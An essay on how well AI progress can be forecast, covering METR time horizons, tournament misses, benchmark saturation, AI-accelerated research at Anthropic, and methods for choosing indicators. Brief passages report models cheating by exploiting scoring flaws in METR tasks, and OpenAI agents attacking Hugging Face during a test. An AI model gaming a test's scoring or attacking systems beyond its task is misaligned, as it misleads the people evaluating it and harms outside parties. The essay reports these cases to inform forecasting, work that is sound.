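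Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, but equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, so some of the speed-up in 2024 is probably an effect of the scale. The scale does not explain the rise from one hour to 12.

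The estimates also depend on which tasks METR chooses. The January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models had not changed. As late as November 2025, METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an on-trend improvement, estimating 162 minutes with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

Properly calculated error bars could have included the result, but they would have been very wide. Under the error model for trends, with only six past yearly changes as data, a miss of this size is a one-standard-deviation error only if horizons move up or down about threefold in a typical year. The forecast for February 2026 would then have been between one and 12 hours, and the trend had started at one hour. If typical shocks were smaller, around 1.8-fold, the result was two standard deviations above the forecast,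 which should happen about once in 40 forecasts. It is fairer to conclude that exponential growth continued at a different rate, and that the long-run trend gave no warning of the change.

### What the forecasting tournaments got wrong

Forecasting tournaments test people's predictions rather than extrapolated trends. In Steinhardt's contest, professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

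| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |

The institute also asked both groups to forecast AI scores on three benchmarks by mid-2025. Across those questions and the olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament, so a good general forecasting record did not help much with AI.

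The olympiad results came from reasoning models, which may explain part of that miss. But the June 2022 misses came more than two years before o1-preview, so forecasters were already underestimating the methods of the time.

The MATH result shows how much a single release can change a score. Google announced its maths model Minerva in the last days of June 2022. The best published result before that was about 7%, so if Google had waited a week, the forecasts would have been too high. Minerva answered each problem many times and gave its most common answer. With one attempt at each problem, it would have scored about 34%. The result was thus an early sign of what extra computation at answer time could do, but the contest recorded only the score.

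Longer-range forecasts cannot be checked yet. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 forecast may therefore be too late, but errors in predicting benchmark scores a year ahead do not show by how much.

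### When a measure wears out

A benchmark can't show improvement once the best systems get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers train for tests that attract attention. The 2021 forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH. By 2025 the best models scored well above 90%, and after that forecasters could learn almost nothing about further progress from the scores.

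By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure was supposed to stay useful for longer, because METR can always add longer tasks, but long tasks are expensive to test on people. The January 2026 set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

Cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, also makes the horizon hard to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. This roughly 24-fold difference is four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster would have to decide what counts as success before extending the trend.

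The tasks may also be too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures companies have published about their own research. Requiring 80% success, he finds that AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times people it hires, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from the Epoch index.

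AI agents are also getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models efficiently, so a single time horizon for "AI research" averages over large differences between kinds of work.

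Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Their update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This evidence counts against assuming that the trend for software tasks extends to judgement of this kind.

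### A second change of pace

Reasoning models may not be the last development to change the rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR had staff at the company for 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

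Few people had predicted this much acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no change in rate. The faster trend became clear only with models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders were extrapolating without the latest data points.

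The finding is less certain than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up, though METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

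Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same report. She reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress without faster growth in training computation, it must have made algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast. New algorithms need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises her estimate to about ten times.

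In informal polls, Anthropic's staff told METR that they were working about 12 times as fast. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If the acceleration feeds on itself, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". Cotra and Kokotajlo are both extrapolating from a speed-up that is about a year old and that the public can only partly inspect.

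A smaller case shows how quickly a recent trend can fail. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI could complete without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure for OpenAI's newest model at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

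### How much warning each trend gave

Computing power gave the longest warning. By 2020 a forecaster could see that training runs would keep growing, and the work of Kaplan and colleagues gave reason to expect better language models as a result. This justified taking transformative AI seriously decades ahead. It was not enough to predict when transformative AI would arrive, as shown by Cotra's revising her forecast by ten years only two years after making it. It also did not indicate whether AI would write software before it could drive a taxi.

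Measured capabilities gave more specific warning, but over a shorter period. Anyone who saw METR's first chart in March 2025 could have correctly planned for AI that does several hours of software work by early 2026, though AI reached the 12-hour mark about 13 months before the long-run trend predicted. The warning was useful to a company deciding which programming jobs to reorganise, but a government that needs two years to pass a law would lose more than half of that time to a 13-month error.

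The change in rate in 2024 had its own early signs in research papers on maths problems and board games published one to three years earlier. These papers did not show when the change would come, and a forecaster would have had to pick them out from thousands of others that led nowhere.

None of these charts measured what AI systems would do when left to themselves. A reader could have expected from the trends that agents would soon be good enough at software to break into other companies' computers, but not that OpenAI's agents would attack the AI company Hugging Face in the middle of a test in July 2026.

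## Whether the trends worth watching can be picked out in advance

Before anyone could forecast how AI agents would behave when left to themselves, someone had to decide that the question was worth asking. A writer who advises decision-makers argued in 2026 that forecasting, as people usually practise it, cannot help with that step. Forecasters put numbers on the possible answers to a question, but someone has to come up with the question first. Which questions matter depends on a person's goals and situation, so the people with a stake in the decision have to come up with them themselves.

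For example, a shareholder in a company that two rivals want to buy can look up the betting odds on each bidder. But she mainly needs to know how each outcome would affect the rest of her investments, and strangers betting on the winner have no reason to ask that.

The argument draws on *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*, in which Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl and their coauthors try to explain how living things cope with the frame problem, the problem of working out what is relevant. A computer program works in a "small world", where somebody has already specified the goal, the options and the facts that count, while animals live in a "large world", where nobody has specified these. Jaeger and his coauthors argue that animals manage by continually balancing opposing needs, such as exploring new possibilities and exploiting familiar ones. The right balance changes with the animal's situation,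 so no boundary between relevant and irrelevant stays correct for long. Jaeger and his coauthors also think that things matter to an animal because it has to keep itself alive, and that no algorithm can reproduce this.

Even if no procedure can decide by itself what is relevant to a ministry, one could still help the ministry's officials decide. Similarly, doctors who use a checklist may overlook fewer symptoms, even though the checklist can't diagnose a patient.

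Having a stake also helps less than the argument suggests. People who care about an outcome can't necessarily tell which developments will bring it about. In 2009, taxi drivers had a far larger stake in the future of taxis than telephone engineers did, but the engineers were probably better placed to see that phones with satellite positioning would let passengers summon a stranger's car.

The argument is therefore good against people who only answer the questions they are given, and weaker against methods for finding better questions.

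### Events that would change an expert's mind

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one such method for the Forecasting Research Institute. They started with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and looked for earlier events that would change informed people's answers. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

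Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate substantially, usually for three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. In the resulting tree, each event is a branching point, with one probability of extinction if it happens and another if it doesn't. The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

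The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how far the answer is expected to move a person's forecast. A question about an event that would transform the forecast but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers then asked for more careful answers on a shortlist. Eleven experts each answered part of the shortlist.

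McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 interview questions with ten AI questions that had attracted many participants on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). This supports the complaint that popular forecasting questions are often not the ones that matter. The popular questions were also more often about how fast AI would advance and less often about the harm it might do.

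Even the top question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty for the average superforecaster. The question was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. That event would be informative largely because it would already be a catastrophe, so a government could not sensibly wait for it. The next question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be stopping many people from using their money, voting or moving about freely. It ranked high because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. With so few participants, none of the differences between individual shortlisted questions was statistically significant.

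The experts had no time to judge 75 questions, so five people who knew their views well helped to choose a shortlist on their behalf. The least encouraging result was that the experts' own ratings bore little relation to those choices. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues had added a question drawn at random from those that both the superforecasters and the five stand-ins had ranked in the bottom half. The experts ranked that question, about whether AI would buy goods and services by itself, second among the questions for 2030. The researchers may well have discarded questions that the experts would have found more useful than the ones they kept.

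People who disagree about a risk also want to watch different things. On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the questions concerned participants found most informative tended to be about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sceptics found questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power more informative. Progress in many AI capabilities seemed unlikely to change either group's mind much. The two studies share superforecasters, so they are not independent evidence, but their results suggest that a government tracking only benchmark scores would gather little evidence that could settle this dispute.

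All these rankings depend on what people expect would change their minds, and they can be wrong about that. Between July 2023 and the following spring, one superforecaster's estimated probability of extinction rose from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether recent events or thinking through scenarios had caused the change.

A tree can be useful even to someone who disagrees with its numbers. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that a person who reads somebody else's tree may find an event worth adding to her own. This is one way to reduce unawareness, provided the other person has thought of something she hasn't.

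### How much an indicator is worth

Suppose an outcome has a 20% chance, and an analyst can watch only one of two indicators. Indicator A has a 50% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the probability of the outcome rises to 35%; if it doesn't, the probability falls to 5%. Indicator B has only a 10% chance of occurring, but it would raise the probability to 65%. If B doesn't occur, the probability falls to 15%.

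One way to compare them is by squared error, the squared gap between the forecast and what happens, with 1 for an outcome that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. For a correct probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), so the analyst starts with 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. With each indicator it becomes

A: 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.65) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.1375

B: 0.1 × (0.65 × 0.35) + 0.9 × (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.1375.

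Both indicators cut the expected error by 0.0225, so a rare, striking signal can be as useful as a common, mild one. But an analyst who watches B will see nothing happen nine times out of ten, and may wrongly conclude that she is wasting her time.

Whether A and B tie depends on the measure. McCaslin and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, which gives more credit for bringing a forecast close to certainty. On that measure, A removes about 15% of the uncertainty and B about 11%, mainly because A can bring the probability down to 5%.

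Neither measure reflects what the analyst's employer could do with the information. Suppose the outcome would cost a ministry 100 units and a precaution would prevent that loss. The ministry takes the precaution whenever it costs less than the expected loss. The table shows the average saving from seeing each indicator before deciding.

| Cost of the precaution | Saving from watching A | Saving from watching B |
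|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the precaution costs 10, the ministry should take it at once, since the expected loss is 20. Only A could change that decision, because good news from A would lower the expected loss to 5, while good news from B would still leave it at 15. If the precaution costs 50, only bad news from B would raise the expected loss enough to justify it. Two equally informative indicators can thus differ completely in usefulness, and the ministry can't tell which to watch until it knows what actions it might take.

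This part of the 2026 argument is convincing. The forecaster can supply the probabilities, but only the ministry knows its options and their costs.

### Capabilities that others depend on

In *Artificial Canaries* (2024, first published in 2021), Cremer and Whittlestone propose using the order in which capabilities develop to find early warnings. They call these warnings canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

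Cremer and Whittlestone start with an event of concern and ask experts what currently prevents it. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers to list the steps towards human-level AI, which is outside the researchers' expertise. Researchers do know the limitations of the methods they use every day, and overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw arrows from each milestone to the others it would make possible. The milestones to watch, called canaries, are those with many arrows leading out of them and those that progress has to pass through.

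For example, people who run online political campaigns might say that voters stop talking to an account once they realise it is automated. The accounts' conversational ability would then be a bottleneck for manipulating voters, and language experts could work out which advances would improve it.

In a trial on human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone used the limitations that 25 experts had named in earlier interviews. They drew the map's arrows themselves and stress that the map is only an illustration. They identified three candidates from it. The first was flexible memory, which they thought would help a system keep learning from new data. The second was the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions. The third was representing information as separate parts that a system can recombine, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning,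 among other abilities.

AI has since mastered grammar and reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics. Researchers still disagree about whether language models represent information in the way the third candidate describes. Either answer weakens the case for using this ability as a canary. If the models have it, nobody could say when they acquired it, and if they lack it, they got these results another way. A bottleneck gives reliable warning only if there is no way round it, and ruling out every alternative is as hard here as in any technology forecast.

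The method should work better for narrow events with observable steps, such as the campaign example. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress after a canary may be too fast for anyone to prepare, and that someone must already have identified the event of concern. The method relies on mapping what leads to that event, so it can't be used for events nobody has thought of.

### Bundles of questions

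Some concerns are too broad for a single forecasting question. *Future Indices*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, suggests asking several narrower questions about the same concern and combining the forecasts into an index. Nuño Sempere recommends this in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* for vague terms such as human-level AI. His colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of that term. An index of several definitions depends less on the quirks of any one.

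An average can also stay the same while the forecasts behind it change. Suppose an analyst tracks the prospect of human-level AI by averaging forecasts on three questions about 2035: whether AI will hold a conversation indistinguishable from a person's, do most office work, and do most physical work. The forecasts are 60%, 40% and 20%, which average 40%. A year later they are 90%, 25% and 5%. The average is still 40%, although AI now seems much more likely to talk like a person and much less likely to replace workers. A labour ministry needs the second and third figures. The analyst could give them more weight, but she would first have to judge that they matter more, which she had hoped to avoid by using an index.

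Sempere adds that bundles take more work to produce and that forecasters find it dull to answer several nearly identical questions. Some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous no matter how many questions people ask about them.

### Searching without a question

Horizon scanners regularly search news, research and patents for early signs of change that nobody asked about, rather than starting from an outcome. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommended searching continuously, because a forecast made once misses everything that appears afterwards. It also recommended letting the public contribute, since no single group can imagine every disruption. Experts are better at judging a signal's importance, but they may overlook ideas from neighbouring fields.

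Analysts have to narrow even an open search. The council calculated that looking for links between pairs of items in a collection of a million could take a trillion computations, and that looking among three at a time could take a million times more. It concluded that analysts must set priorities before they gather the data. People still have to read the results, even though computers are much faster now. If one comparison in a million gave a false alarm, a trillion comparisons would give a million false alarms.

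Programs can now do some of that reading. In *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) looked for fields that were starting to draw on each other, because important technologies often appear where fields meet. They used a small language model to reduce scientific papers to three-part statements, such as "transformer; rely; attention mechanisms". They then measured the overlap between two topics by dividing the number of statements about both by the number about at least one, so ten out of 100 would be an overlap of 10%. A rising overlap suggests that the fields are converging.

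They tested the first step against 547 statements they had labelled by hand. Given a few examples, the chosen model always produced the right format. About 8% of its statements contained terms that did not match the text, compared with 7% for the human labels.

The second step had no comparable test. Sternfeld and colleagues applied it to 278,625 papers and 9,793 patent applications, mostly from 2018 to 2024, but they had already decided to study large language models and chose the topics accordingly. They say the term "large language model" emerged only in 2019. They also discarded terms that few papers used heavily, based on a reference collection that included every paper from the last three months of 2023. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove an idea while it is still obscure, when a warning would be most useful.

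Several pairs of topics converged quickly, but only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and some had begun to separate again by 2024. The most lasting link was between chatbots and retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. Related terms became common in patent applications about 18 months later than in papers. Sternfeld and colleagues take this delay as a sign that papers give early warning, but American patent applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months, which may explain some of it. Sternfeld and colleagues leave it to later research to test how well their method predicts. A fairer test would use only papers published by 2019, specify no field, and count how many of the convergences the program found later mattered.

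Interviewers, mapmakers and text-mining programs can rank only what some person or text has already named. Text mining has the widest reach, because a text may mention a development nobody on the forecasting team has considered. A good scan in 1937 could have found penicillin, which had already been described in print, but not the splitting of uranium, which was discovered the following year.

### Practical obstacles

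Sempere gives several reasons why forecasters struggle with AI even when their questions are good. Questions about the distant future give them little feedback, so they can't learn much from their mistakes. Forecasters who practise on short-term questions may also pick up habits that serve them badly on long-term ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. If a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, there is an 82% chance that none will start in ten years. Until one does, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2%. An organisation that chooses forecasters by their records may therefore end up with people who dismiss rare signals such as indicator B.

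Precise questions take a lot of work to write, even when the subject seems easy to measure. Sempere gives the example of how much computing power a dollar buys. The answer depends on how precisely the chip does its arithmetic, and on whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as one operation or two. Prices are also unclear, because a chipmaker may invest in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's own products.

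Another problem is that the questions people care about most can't be usefully settled. By the time anyone could settle a bet on whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, for example, it would be too late to act on the answer. Forecasters can ask about earlier events instead, but then they have to decide which events are good substitutes.

Incentives also make it harder to pick out important trends in advance. Forecasting websites often reward quick answers to many questions, and competing forecasters have reason to keep their best arguments to themselves. The people who could spend a week on one important question are mostly hobbyists with other jobs.

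Sempere suspects that forecasters of AI often lack the correct hypothesis altogether, and says that observers in general failed to predict the rise of large language models. He does not conclude that people should give up forecasting for something else, and he thinks scenario planners might do even worse. They may assume that they know roughly how events will unfold and have no way of noticing that every scenario is wrong. This is a fair criticism of a workshop that writes four scenarios and stops, but it has less force against planners who use signposts and keep searching for futures in which their plan fails.

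### Choosing a trend

The record of past forecasts suggests five things to look for when choosing a trend to watch. They are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested them as a set.

A trend used for forecasting should have a causal link to the outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But the chess trend was almost no help in predicting when AI would recognise a dog or drive a car. Training computation was a better guide to language models because Kaplan and colleagues had measured how the models' performance improved with it.

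A long record also helps. It made Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts more accurate. METR's time horizons are a partial exception, but the older data still let people see that the pace had changed. A new measure can have a long record if researchers can apply it to old systems, as METR did with models going back to 2019.

A trend is more likely to be worth watching if it has already continued through a change of technique. The number of transistors on a chip, for instance, kept rising through several changes in manufacturing methods. A measure tied to one technique can stop being useful without anyone noticing. For example, anyone who judged AI only by how well models predict text after pretraining would have missed the gains that reasoning models made through later training.

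The measure also needs room to rise. A forecaster can estimate how long it will stay useful from its current level, its ceiling and its rate of growth. In February 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour, and METR's tasks later proved unreliable above 16 hours. That left four doublings, which would take more than two years at the long-run pace of about seven months per doubling, or 16 months at the recent pace of four months. METR warned of the limit in May 2026, after 15 months. Someone who plans to rely on a measure for five years should check whether anyone is building its replacement.

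Finally, somebody should be able to say what they would do differently if the trend went up or down. Sempere complains that a well-known AI tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus included questions such as how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint server by 2030. It is hard to think of a decision that depends on the answer. Experts recognised this weakness early. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 32 of them which research on AI forecasting should come first, the 15 who took part put how to make forecasts guide action among the highest priorities, along with the quality of the measures.

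These criteria often conflict. The measures closest to a decision, such as the share of an AI company's research done by AI, tend to be new, and outsiders may be unable to check them. Computing power has a much longer record but is only loosely related to any particular job or danger. A forecaster who can follow ten series might therefore choose some of each kind and include one or two that she expects to be irrelevant, replacing those every year.

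The forecaster who had to choose ten series in 2019 provides a rough test of these criteria. Victories at board games would have scored badly because their causal link to most kinds of work was weak. Test miles by driverless cars measured effort more than ability. Next-word prediction, which she crossed off, would have scored better. Researchers had measured it for decades, it had kept improving as they moved from counting phrases to neural networks, and it still had room to improve.

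She would have been unsure whether better next-word prediction meant better performance on other tasks. In February 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2, a program trained only to predict the next word, could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent without further training. This was weak evidence of a link, because GPT-2 did most of these things badly, but it was a reason to keep the series on her list. By 2024 she would have needed to reconsider this, because reasoning models were improving in ways that next-word prediction did not measure.
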